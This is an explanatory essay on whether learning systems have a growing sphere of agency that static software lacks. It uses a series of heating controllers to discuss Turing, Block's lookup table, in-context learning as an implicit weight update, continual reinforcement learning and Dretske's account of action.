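# Whether Learning Systems Have a Growing Sphere of Agency That Static Software Lacks

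## The claim and the terms it uses

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour changes lastingly because of what it encounters, usually so that it does better by some measure. Static software is a program that keeps turning inputs into outputs by the rules its makers gave it. A payroll program that applies a tax table is static software, while a mail filter that gets better at catching junk as people mark messages is a learning system. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much this difference matters, and in particular whether it has anything to do with agency, the capacity to act towards ends.

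The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in a Davos session, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (World Economic Forum, 2026), that AI is an agent and more than a tool because it "can learn and change by itself and make decisions by itself" (quoted in Digital Watch's summary of the same title). His argument combines learning and deciding, but a machine can do either without the other. The computer scientist Ian Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, emphasizes a system's ability to work out new courses of action while it runs: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, doubt that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, since automated planning, adaptive control and learning from feedback all have long histories.

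### Four statements in one claim

The claim is that a learning system has a growing sphere of agency that static software lacks. A sphere of agency is the range of outcomes a system can bring about through its own choices. The claim contains four statements, and no single writer seems to have defended all four.

1. Self-revision: learning systems can change their own information model, meaning whatever a system stores about its surroundings, itself or its task and uses to choose outputs, and static software cannot.
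2. Difference in kind: this sets the two apart in kind and not merely in degree.
3. Ownership: the resulting agency belongs to the individual system.
4. Growth: that agency increases as the system learns.

Someone can accept that learning systems revise themselves and still reject the rest of the claim. Foster thinks agency should count as a basic idea of computer science in its own right, but still describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable settings and planners, to systems that generate open-ended courses of action. The claim of ownership fails if the agency really lies with the engineers who retrain the system, or with some larger arrangement of which it is a component. The claim of growth fails if learning makes a system better at one job but no more able to bring about any other outcome.

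### Four heating controllers

A house with a boiler illustrates the differences. The owner sets the target temperature to 19°C, and one of four controllers switches the boiler on and off. None of the four can change the target.

Controller A switches the boiler on when the thermometer reads below 19°C and off otherwise. Nothing that happens in the house changes this rule.

Controller B stores a week of readings and applies a fixed formula to them. Suppose B starts the morning heating twenty minutes early for every degree that last week's average night temperature was below 19°C. After a week of nights averaging 16°C, B starts an hour early, and after a week averaging 13°C, two hours. The twenty-minute figure was set at the factory, though someone who watched only the boiler might think B was learning. If the owner fits a weaker boiler, twenty minutes per degree will be too little, and the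 house will be cold at breakfast all winter because B can't change the figure.

Controller C learns from its own switching how the house warms, and times the heating by that model. A simple version predicts the temperature ten minutes ahead:

T(next) = T + h·u − l·(T − T(out))

T is the temperature indoors and T(out) the temperature outdoors; u is 1 when the boiler is on and 0 when it is off; h is the temperature rise from ten minutes of heating; and l is the fraction of the indoor-outdoor temperature difference that the house loses in that time. After each step, C compares its prediction with the thermometer and adjusts h and l to shrink the error. C runs the model forward to choose when to start heating. With 15°C indoors, 5°C outdoors, h at 0.6 and l at 0.01, the model passes 19°C after nine steps, or an hour and a half. If the owner fits a boiler half as strong, C's adjustments gradually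 lower h towards 0.3. The same climb then takes 23 steps, or nearly four hours, so C starts that much earlier without anyone having reprogrammed it.

Controller D does all this and can also choose what to test, check its own errors and replace the variables in its model. It might run the boiler for twenty minutes on a mild afternoon, when nobody needs the heat, to get a better estimate of h. If its errors cluster on windy days, D can replace outdoor temperature with a measure that accounts for wind. C cannot do that however long it runs, because it can change only h and l in its model.

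Where agency begins in this series depends on the definition. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) propose "functional agency", which a system has if it acts toward an objective, can represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They treat functional agency as a matter of degree and exclude thermostats, which rules out A. B adjusts to its past in a loose sense, but its makers worked out how the boiler affects the house and B itself has no representation of this, so it seems to fail as well. C meets all three conditions. Its adaptation is what Miehling and colleagues call parametric, meaning that it updates the link between situation and action. D comes closer to reflective adaptation, which they illustrate with human beings, who can discard a model that has gone wrong.

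Foster would be less inclined to credit C with agency. He cites adaptive controllers, which tune settings inside a control law of fixed structure, as examples of systems that execute a policy their designers chose. D lies further along his continuum, though a device that can only switch on and off is hardly open-ended. The two accounts therefore disagree about C, the clearest case of a learner in the series. Functional agency covers only the choice of means, so the owner's control of the target does not disqualify C or D under that definition. That control would matter on any account that requires an agent to have ends of its own.

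### Programs, weights and training

A program is a set of instructions for a computer, and data is the material the instructions work on. Computing has long relied on keeping the two apart. As Foster describes it, computers run trusted programs and process inputs without executing them. Learning makes the boundary harder to place. C's h and l are numbers in memory, like B's stored readings, but they do part of what a fixed formula does in B. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units of arithmetic, and its weights are the corresponding adjustable numbers. Two networks with the same design can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

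Training sets a system's weights before the system is used. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain a definition in the European Union's AI Act, distinguish a building phase from a use phase and note that a feature present in one may be absent from the other. Learning often happens only in the building phase. A frozen system is a trained system whose weights no longer change while it is in use. If a manufacturer ran C for a winter in a test house, then locked h and l before copying the device for sale, every buyer would own a frozen C.

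In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that pair each input with the right output. The Commission's example is a spam filter. People label messages as spam or not spam, training finds patterns that go with the labels, and the filter applies those patterns to new mail. C also fits h and l by supervised learning, since the thermometer shows the right answer to each prediction ten minutes later.

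In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result, and gradually finds which actions bring more reward over time. Harvey Mudd College's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* stresses that such a method has no examples of optimal behaviour to copy. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. A reinforcement learner in the same house might lose a point for every minute below 19°C after seven o'clock and another for every minute of wasted heating, and try different starting times until the losses shrank. It could end up heating the house as well as C does, without any model of how houses warm.

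### Where a learned change is stored

C stores what it has learned in two numbers. Systems built on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can store what they learn in three places, which differ in how long a change usually lasts.

A change in the weights lasts until further training overwrites it or somebody restores an older copy. A change in the current context, meaning the instructions, examples and conversation in the model's present input, usually lasts for one session. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the context while the weights stay the same. Outside memory is a file or database from which the surrounding software copies passages into the context, and it lasts across sessions until somebody deletes it. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) gives much the same lifetimes.

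These are only typical lifetimes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, point out that where a change is stored does not determine how long it lasts, because designers can keep an external memory for years without any training and can discard a weight update as soon as a task ends. They also describe a way to find where a change is stored. An experimenter removes the supplied examples, blocks retrieval from the memory or restores the earlier weights, one at a time, and sees which step makes the improvement disappear.

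In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared two ways experience can alter a system's later behaviour, through its weights θ and through its context c. They write the policy as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of the system's possible outputs given both. They gave a fairly small language model 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory, and scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from that task. Without any adaptation, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of its earlier attempts in the context raised this to 49.4% in the best arrangement, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Most of the gain therefore came without changing the weights, although tasks that share an environment favour replaying old attempts. The records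 also carried over from task to task, so they lasted much longer than an ordinary session.

Contexts have limited room, so software often replaces old material with summaries. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that 36.8% of the knowledge survived three rounds of summarising, compared with 80.4% when training moved it into the weights.

Memory stored outside the model avoids some of this loss, which matters in practice because most agents built on language models run with frozen weights, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). Its software retrieves a stored skill, has the frozen model carry it out, and rewrites the skill based on the result, so the policy of the whole system changes as the memory does. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that a frozen agent with such a memory solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The accumulated memory also helped when it was attached to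 a different model. This complicates ownership, because it is hard to say that an ability belongs to one system when an engineer can move it to another by copying a file.

Xu and colleagues would reply that the frozen model never acquired the ability. They compare outside memory to a diary, useful only to someone who consults it, and they note that the model's weights after any number of sessions are the same as at the start (θ_t = θ_0). They also prove a result about tasks that combine pairs of concepts, of which there are k(k − 1)/2 for k concepts. If the frozen model cannot work out unseen pairs accurately enough from the examples it retrieves, the number of examples the memory must hold grows with k², whereas a suitable learner that updates its weights needs a number set mainly by the complexity of the combining rule. The proof does not establish this difference when the model can already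 infer the rule from its context, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the two approaches on leading models with equal computing power.

### Adapting and acting

A system can adapt without being able to act. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that language models can adjust their responses without an interface to the outside world or permission to use one. Being able to describe an action in text does not give a model the means to perform it. If the wire between C and the boiler is cut and the owner switches the boiler by hand, C can keep improving its estimates of h and l from the readings, but it has no effect on the house. A, with its wire intact, heats the house every winter without learning anything.

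The Commission makes a similar distinction in law between autonomy, meaning some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness after deployment. Of the two, it treats only autonomy as necessary for a system to be an AI system under the Act. Foster adds that capability differs from authority. An agent may have the means to delete a database but not the permission of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

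If an electrician spends an afternoon connecting C to the window blinds, C can bring about a wider range of outcomes without learning anything. Ten winters of learning alone would leave C with the same single switch, though it would use that switch more precisely, so that the house reaches 19°C at seven instead of at half past eight. Whether that precision counts as a larger sphere of agency depends on how one measures the sphere.

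### How the four statements can be tested

Self-revision and difference in kind both depend on whether a learning system is a different kind of program. In-context learning complicates that question, because a network with frozen weights can behave like a learner. Two philosophical positions also bear on difference in kind. Fred Dretske tied agency to a history of learning, and Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tied it to still being able to adapt. Measuring how far a system's agency extends is a way to test growth. Ownership depends on which capacities would make learning a system's own, and it also raises the practical question of who controls a system, and who answers for it, after release. Current systems that update themselves provide evidence about both self-revision and growth.

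## Whether a learning system is a different kind of program

### Turing's puzzle about changing rules

In the last part of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) raised a puzzle about machines that learn. A machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever its history and whatever changes it has gone through. If the rules already cover everything learning could do to the machine, it is hard to see how learning could change them.

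Turing agreed that the complete rules never change. He wrote that the rules that do change are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States but didn't explain it. Presumably he meant that Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws under a procedure that stays the same.

Controller C, the heating controller that learns how its house warms, has both a current rule and a complete rule. The current rule turns this morning's temperatures into a starting time. It changes after the owner fits a weaker boiler, so that C starts heating earlier on the same sort of morning. The complete rule turns every reading C has ever taken into a starting time. It includes the procedure for adjusting h and l, the two numbers in C's model of the house, and has stayed the same since C left the factory. People who say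 that C changes its rules may not disagree with people who say that it follows fixed rules, because they may be talking about different rules.

People also learn under fixed laws. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing separates "rules of conduct", such as stopping at red lights, from "laws of behaviour", meaning the laws of nature as they apply to a human body. A child who learns to stop at red lights gains a rule of conduct, but the laws of nature do not change. If having complete, fixed rules meant that a machine could not learn, then by the same reasoning children could not learn either.

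Turing was partly replying to Ada Lovelace. In her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, she wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing thought her description fit the evidence she had but did not prove that machines cannot learn. He added that the Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it mimic any digital machine, including one that learns.

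He also considered two later versions of her remark. The first was that machines never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. The second was that machines never surprise us. He replied that they often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

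Turing's reply about surprise counts against Lovelace, but it doesn't support the view that learning machines are special. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers by studying earlier ones. Such a program need not learn anything, so static software can be hard to predict too. In another reply, more relevant to learning, Turing says that someone who programs an ordinary calculation aims at a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, while the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it.

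### The equivalence argument

Turing's concession about complete rules supports a three-premise argument that learning does not make a program a different kind of program.

1. Every learner that runs on a computer is a fixed program working on changing data.
2. A fixed program, together with its starting data, fixes an output for every possible history of inputs.
3. Two systems that give the same outputs for all histories do not differ in kind.

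For any learner and any length of history, somebody could in principle write a list that gives the learner's output for every history up to that length. A program that only looks up entries in this list is static software, because its rules never change, and it gives the same outputs as the learner for all of those histories. If all three premises hold, the two programs do not differ in kind.

The premise that every learner is a fixed program holds even for programs that rewrite their own instructions, although "program" then refers to the interpreter that runs them, one level further down. Turing expected that machines would, in the near future, observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their programs to serve some purpose better. Suppose that controller D replaces the line of code that predicts from outdoor temperature with one that allows for wind. An interpreter, which may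 be another program or the processor's circuits, still has to read D's instructions and carry them out. It follows the same cycle before and after the change: read the next instruction, carry it out, move on. D's code is data to the interpreter, just as h and l are data to C.

The argument needs a clear boundary around the system. If a technician opens D's case and solders in a different chip, nobody could have predicted the change from a record of thermometer readings. The fixed rules would then have to cover the technician as well.

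The premise about outputs needs a small correction, because some programs use random numbers. Turing thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine. Such a program fixes the probability of each output but not the output itself. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines an agent as any function λ that assigns probabilities to the next action for every history, where a history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The definition doesn't mention weights, memory or code, so on this account an agent is just the complete rule.

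Melkikh draws too much from fixed, complete rules in *Can an Organism Adapt Itself to Unforeseen Circumstances?*, which concludes that all behaviour programs are inborn, in humans as well as in other animals. He models an organism as a closed system with a set of internal objects and a set of operations on them. When the organism meets a pattern that matches none of its objects, no operation applies and it can do nothing new. In this model, apparent learning is only the selection of an existing program. But Melkikh assumes at the start that neither the objects nor the operations can change, and that new combinations of old objects do not count as new. The conclusion that an organism cannot update its knowledge follows directly from those assumptions, as his short proof shows.

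C shows what is wrong with them. C's memory could hold the value 0.3 for h from the day it left the factory, just as a keyboard can produce any novel. But that does not mean C already held the information that this boiler raises the temperature by 0.3 degrees in ten minutes. A fixed, complete rule limits what a system could come to store, but we can learn little from the rule about what the system stores now.

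### A table in place of a learner

The premise that programs with the same outputs are the same kind of program is the most disputed of the three. A simple learner makes this premise easier to judge. Suppose a program predicts each toss of a coin that may be biased. It keeps two counters, one for heads and one for tails, and predicts whichever side has come up more often.

A table could make the same predictions with one entry for each sequence of tosses. For 20 tosses it would need 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, which an ordinary computer could store easily. For 300 tosses it would need about 2 × 10^90 entries, which would fill about 2 × 10^78 disks if each disk held a trillion. The learner would still need only its two counters, with nine binary digits each. It needs so little storage because it ignores the order of the tosses. After 300 tosses, the counters can be in only 301 states. The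 table has a separate entry for every order, even though all sequences with the same number of heads get the same prediction.

The table is static software because its rules stay as its makers left them. It is also a learning system by the behavioural definition, because it predicts differently after twenty heads than after twenty tails, and recording earlier flips improves its predictions of a biased coin. The two terms therefore overlap, and distinguishing two separate kinds of program requires a further condition.

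Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), looked for such a condition inside the machine. He imagined programmers who list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. A person types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block estimated roughly 10^15 meaningful sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, yet Block held that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, two systems can match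 in every output and still differ in something important.

Drew McDermott (2013) disputes the verdict on the table in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Any computer that runs for a limited time passes through a finite number of states, so its possible runs form a tree like Block's. An automatic procedure could therefore turn a working computer model of a mind into a table, without anyone writing the replies. McDermott regards the table as an "optimized" version of the model and argues that anyone who credits the model with beliefs should credit the table with the same ones.

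This removes one reason for dismissing the table, namely that human authors thought of every reply in it. But an automatic procedure that built the coin table would still have to determine what the counter program does after each of the 2 × 10^90 sequences and store the results. The table can work without learning during use because something else has already worked out the outcome of learning from every possible experience.

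Even if Block is right, his distinction does not separate learners from static software. He suspects that the table lacks a certain richness of processing, perhaps the use of general principles of learning and problem solving. A route planner that works out every journey afresh solves problems but never learns, and his distinction seems to group it with learners. Rejecting the premise stops the equivalence argument, but it separates systems that look up answers from systems that work them out.

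Compactness has the same problem. The contrast in size is sharp, since each further toss doubles the number of possible sequences, while each counter needs one more binary digit only when the number of tosses doubles. McDermott gives a similar example from conversation. If somebody says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a full table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program that stores the name in one location can use a single branch for all of them. But remembering a name is at most a modest kind of learning, and Controller B, which applies a factory formula to a week of readings, is also vastly smaller than a table of every possible week.

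Block considered whether the definition of intelligence could include avoiding this kind of explosion, an idea he took from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, but he found the condition ambiguous. A cleverly trimmed table might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail, because nobody has shown that human thought does more than postpone it.

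### Frozen networks that learn

Static programs that imitate learners make it hard to separate learning systems from static ones, and so do frozen networks. By the usual engineering test, frozen networks have stopped learning, but they can still do in-context learning. Researchers first noted this ability in GPT-3, an early large language model, and later in large vision models, according to *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025).

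One account of in-context learning treats the context as a temporary change to the model's weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) analyse the transformer block, a unit that most language models repeat many times. In each block, an attention layer combines information from different places in the input, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron then processes the result. They prove that running the block with a context gives the same output as removing the context and changing the perceptron's weights in a particular way.

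Suppose, using single numbers for simplicity, that the attention layer outputs 2 when the network sees a question alone and 3 when some examples come before the question. Multiplying by the next weight, 10, gives 20 and 30. Raising that weight to 15 also gives 30 without the examples, because the attention layer still outputs 2.

Real networks use lists of numbers and grids of weights. Write x for the question, C for the context, A(x) for what the attention layer passes on without the context, and A(C, x) for what it passes on with it. Let ΔA be the difference between them and W the perceptron's first grid of weights. In the simplest version of the block, the required change is

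ΔW = (W·ΔA)·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x). Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)·A(x) = W·A(C, x), which is the equality that the proof needs. The change has what mathematicians call rank one, meaning that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, a very restricted way of altering a grid.

The stored W stays the same, and giving the unchanged block a longer input has the same result as changing the weights would. ΔW also depends on x, so a different question after the same examples requires a different ΔW. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* makes explicit that the update in the original result is for the last position in the input, and that other positions have their own updates. The context therefore does not produce a single new set of weights that handles every question, as a round of training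 would.

The algebra also holds for any context. A page of random letters before the question also shifts the attention layer's output, and some ΔW will match that shift, so equivalence to a weight change is not evidence of learning. That evidence has to come from performance, as in tests of linear regression in context. The network is given pairs of numbers that follow a rule it has not encountered, such as 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and then has to supply the number that goes with 4. *A Simple Generalisation* used tasks of this kind to train a five-layer transformer and study its implicit updates. Dherin and colleagues claim only that the mechanism may help explain in-context learning, which they say is still largely not understood.

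Their result does undermine using weights as the dividing line. The same change in behaviour can be described as new data for an old rule or as a new rule for the old data. This holds well beyond transformers. B feeds its stored readings into its factory formula, but it would behave the same way if it instead got a new formula each week that used no stored readings. Turing had remarked in passing that mechanism and writing were, for his purposes, almost synonymous.

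C is much like a frozen language model. Its code stays fixed while h and l change, just as the model's weights stay fixed while its context changes. Anyone who says the model does not learn because its weights never change should say the same of C, whose code never changes. A context usually has a shorter life, but a designer can save it to a file, so this does not separate the two cases. Whether a frozen system can still be an agent is a further question, and the answer may differ under accounts that require an agent to adapt.

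### When a system is still learning

Abel and colleagues' definition of continual learning shows why these disputes are hard to settle by inspecting the machine. Reinforcement learning research usually treats learning as a search for a good policy, which can end once the system has found one. Abel and colleagues wanted a precise account of agents that never stop learning.

The definition of continual reinforcement learning starts with a basis, which is any non-empty set of agents chosen as the basic behaviours. A learning rule σ selects one member of the basis after each history. The basis generates an agent λ if, for some learning rule, λ always acts as the currently selected member would, so that λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can occur. An agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, a single member matches it from then on, whatever happens next. An agent that never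 reaches the basis is a continual learner. A problem is an instance of continual reinforcement learning if all its best agents are continual learners.

For C, a natural basis is the set of controllers that plan with fixed values of h and l. C moves from one of these to another as it adjusts its estimates. If the estimates settle, C behaves like one fixed controller from then on and has stopped learning. If noise in the thermometer keeps shifting h between 0.599 and 0.601, C never matches any single member exactly and counts as a continual learner, although the owner would notice no difference. Abel and colleagues mention a variant of the definition that requires only a close enough match, under which this C would have stopped learning.

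The outcome also depends on the choice of basis. If the basis includes C itself, that member matches C from the first reading onwards, so C never learns. Controller A, the plain thermostat, is a continual learner if the basis consists of two agents, one that always keeps the boiler on and one that always keeps it off. A switches between them whenever the temperature crosses 19°C, so it never settles on either one as long as the house keeps warming and cooling.

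A better example would not avoid this problem, because Abel and colleagues prove that for every agent and environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. They say one can understand any agent "as if" it were searching through a basis, and they accept that its behaviour has many plausible interpretations.

Engineers usually choose a basis by first deciding what form a policy will take, for example a neural network of a certain size. Each setting of the weights is then one member of the basis, and the training method is the rule for moving between settings. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which builds on the definition, similarly describes the basis as a core set of fixed baseline behaviours. A frozen language model, including everything it would do in every context, is a single member of such a basis, so it is not learning. If the basis instead consists of policies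 that respond only to the latest message, the same model keeps switching between them as a conversation goes on. Both descriptions are accurate, because whether a frozen model learns depends on which behaviours are treated as fixed.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's observations influence its actions. It also treats an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities, so a learner and a lookup table with the same outputs have exactly the same plasticity in the same environment. Even a thermostat has some plasticity if the temperature in the house varies.

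### Information the makers never had

A difference might still lie in information that reaches a system after its makers have finished with it, but receiving such information is not enough to make the difference. B receives a week of temperatures that nobody at the factory could have known. The coin table receives information too, since its current place in the table records every toss so far. After 300 tosses, that record is 300 binary digits long, which is more than the learner's two counters retain.

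The information that links a system's actions to their results matters more. B's makers supplied that information, and they had to know something about boilers to get it right. C gets it from the house, which is why C can adjust to a weaker boiler and B cannot. C's makers never knew the value 0.3, and anyone else may not have known it either.

Block made a similar distinction when critics told him that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replied that if the table produces a clever pun, somebody put that pun there. But if engineers build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents. He also compared the table to a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies because a person at the other end hears the questions, whereas the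 table's programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

The table's dependence on its makers is clear when it is asked about recent events. Block's critics pointed out that a table recorded last year would have no information about this year's news. He answered that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, or reprogram the machine from time to time. A frozen language model also lacks information about events after its training, but it can use an account of them placed in its context. A complete table could do so too, but only because its makers had prepared responses in advance to every account anyone might give.

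This difference depends on when the design is considered finished, not on where the system stores its data or which part is called the program. The frozen C from the manufacturer's test house contains figures that its programmers never wrote down, but for the buyer it is as fixed as B, and it will heat a draughty cottage using the figures for the test house.

It can be clear whether a single quantity, such as the strength of the boiler, was supplied by the makers or learned by the system from its surroundings. Whole systems are harder to sort, because each takes some things from its makers. Even D, which unlike C can change the variables in its model, works with sensors and ways of testing ideas that its makers provided. C and D revise their information models in a way that A and B do not, and we can say exactly which parts they revise. But to divide all programs into two kinds, we would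 need a reason to treat one of those parts as decisive, and neither the fixed program underneath nor the ability to learn gives us one.

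## Whether agency requires a history of learning

The American philosopher of mind Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and again in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), that behaviour is action only if an internal state causes it because of what that state indicates about the world. In his view, learning gives a state this kind of control. If he is right, two systems that now behave alike can differ in agency because only one of them learned to behave that way.

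### Dretske's argument

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, trace the argument to a puzzle about explanation. A man walks from his living room to the kitchen because, he says, he wanted a drink and thought there was a beer in the fridge. A physiologist could explain the same walk by nerve impulses and muscle contractions without mentioning beer. If that explanation is complete, it is hard to see what difference it made that the man's belief was about beer. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, argues that this worry is misplaced and that even Dretske conceded too much to it. Dretske answered it by separating two questions that people ask in the same words.

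Suppose a friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. It does not explain why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner wants to cool the house, or to let the dog out in warm weather. Dretske calls this second kind of cause the structuring cause. It explains why the system is arranged so that a particular state leads to a particular movement.

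In Dretske's account, meaning helps explain behavior through the structuring cause. He builds meaning up from indication, which is only strong correlation. A wide fifth ring in a tree indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, whether or not anyone looks at it. In dry country the same ring also indicates a wet year, and most states indicate several things at once.

A rat in a box shows how what an internal state indicates can come to affect behavior. Food arrives if the rat presses a lever while a light is on. A state inside the rat occurs when the light is on, but at first it has no particular effect on the rat's paws. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever with the light on, and eats. As this happens repeatedly, the state comes to cause pressing. A state that occurred with an irrelevant noise would not have gained the same control, because the noise did not predict when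 pressing would bring food. So the fact that the state indicates the light helps explain why it now moves the paw. From then on, Dretske held, the state has the function of indicating the light, and the rat has a simple belief that the light is on. He thought the belief about the beer differed mainly in being connected to a much richer network of other beliefs.

Lockery and Stich compared this sketch with what biologists knew about *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when touched. If experimenters pair activity in one touch-sensitive neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron comes to produce a stronger withdrawal of the gill, while an unpaired neuron gains no such advantage. The connection that grows is the one from the neuron whose activity predicted the shock, much as Dretske's account requires. The shock came whatever the slug did, whereas the rat had to press for its food,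 but Dretske's account attaches no importance to this difference.

### Three conditions and some simple cases

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, condenses the account into three conditions. An output of type B is an action if:

1. internal states of some type R are correlated with a feature E of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in R-states;
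3. this learning happens partly because R-states are correlated with E.

Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, and because the red pellets taste good, a connection forms between that visual state and pecking. If the state had not coincided with the presence of red pellets, pecking in that state would not have been rewarded and the connection would not have formed. Once the connection has formed, the bird is acting when it sees a red pellet and pecks at it.

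A thermostat meets only the first condition. The curve of its metal strip varies with the temperature, but the thermostat never learned to switch on the heating. An engineer wired it to do so because the strip indicates temperature, so indication helps explain the wiring, but only through the engineer's beliefs. Dretske's other example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must vary with the season and cause the change, but the plant did not learn this either.

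Controller A, the plain thermostat from the series of heating controllers, fails for the same reason. Controller B applies a factory formula to a week of readings, and its stored average varies with how cold the nights have been. But its makers fixed the relationship between that average and the starting time, so a run of cold nights changes the average but not the relationship.

Controller C, which learns how the house warms, meets all three conditions. After the owner fits a weaker boiler, C learns to start heating earlier on the same readings. It learns this partly because its thermometer tracks the house's temperature; a thermometer stuck at 15°C would have led to different estimates. C's makers decided that it should heat a cold house, but C learned when to start, so the early start is more plausibly C's action than the general tendency to heat when it is cold.

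### Why evolution or design would not do as well

Butlin reports that Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, questioned why only learning should count as a source of the fit Dretske wants between the internal state, the outside world and the behaviour. Natural selection or a competent engineer can also produce that fit.

One reply is that without the learning condition, the thermostat and the scarlet gilia would be agents. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and it rather assumes the answer. Dretske needs the condition to get the verdicts he wants, but that won't persuade somebody who doesn't mind calling a thermostat a very poor sort of agent.

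Butlin suggests a better reply, based on the idea in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook that an autonomous system relies to some degree on more than its designers' knowledge. By that standard, C has some autonomy in how it treats the boiler, and B has none. The reply can also cover the gilia, if we count the information that went into its genes as part of what it started with. Butlin accepts that the learning condition needs more justification, but grants it to Dretske for the sake of argument.

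The reply about autonomy has a difficulty that affects any history requirement. C's independence is valuable partly because C can cope with the next boiler too. Locking h and l would take away that ability but leave C's history of learning intact. So anyone who values learning for the flexibility it brings has a reason to ask whether a system can still learn. To defend a requirement about the past itself, Dretske needs his original idea that the explanation of a movement includes the experience that set up the link.

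In "Can Intelligence Be Artificial?" (1993), Dretske concluded from his own theory that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and whatever comes from learning is not artificial. Butlin finds this odd, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks. The argument seems to conflate making a system that learns with supplying what it learns. C's makers built the device and its method of adjustment, but its estimates came from the house. Similarly, people have bred dogs for thousands of years, but a dog still learns for itself which cupboard holds the biscuits. If "artificial" just means that the maker supplied all the links, Dretske's conclusion is true of A and B but doesn't apply to C.

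### What the internal state is about

Lockery and Stich object to a different step in the theory, the one from a learned link to a belief. They use Dretske's own example of monarch butterflies, which store a foul-tasting poison from the milkweed they feed on. Viceroy butterflies look almost the same but taste fine. A bird that has eaten a few bad monarchs avoids both kinds. Suppose it has also eaten, without ill effects, a viceroy or two and one monarch that had stored no poison.

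The state that makes the bird turn away correlates with noxious monarchs, with monarchs generally, and with the whole class of monarchs and viceroys. On Dretske's theory, it represents only noxious monarchs, because only they punished the bird and so only they explain why the state now makes it turn away. Lockery and Stich apply the same reasoning to the rat. Suppose the experimenter feeds it after only some of the presses it makes while the light is on. Its internal state would then represent only the flashes on which food followed, yet the rat also presses during the other flashes and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If we say instead that the state represents everything that triggers it, then the state never misrepresents anything, and an animal that cannot be wrong does not have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

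C has the same problem. Its reading varies with the air temperature both in the living room and inside its casing. As long as the two temperatures stay equal, nothing in C's learning distinguishes them, so when the sun heats the casing, it is hard to say whether C is wrong about the room or right about the casing.

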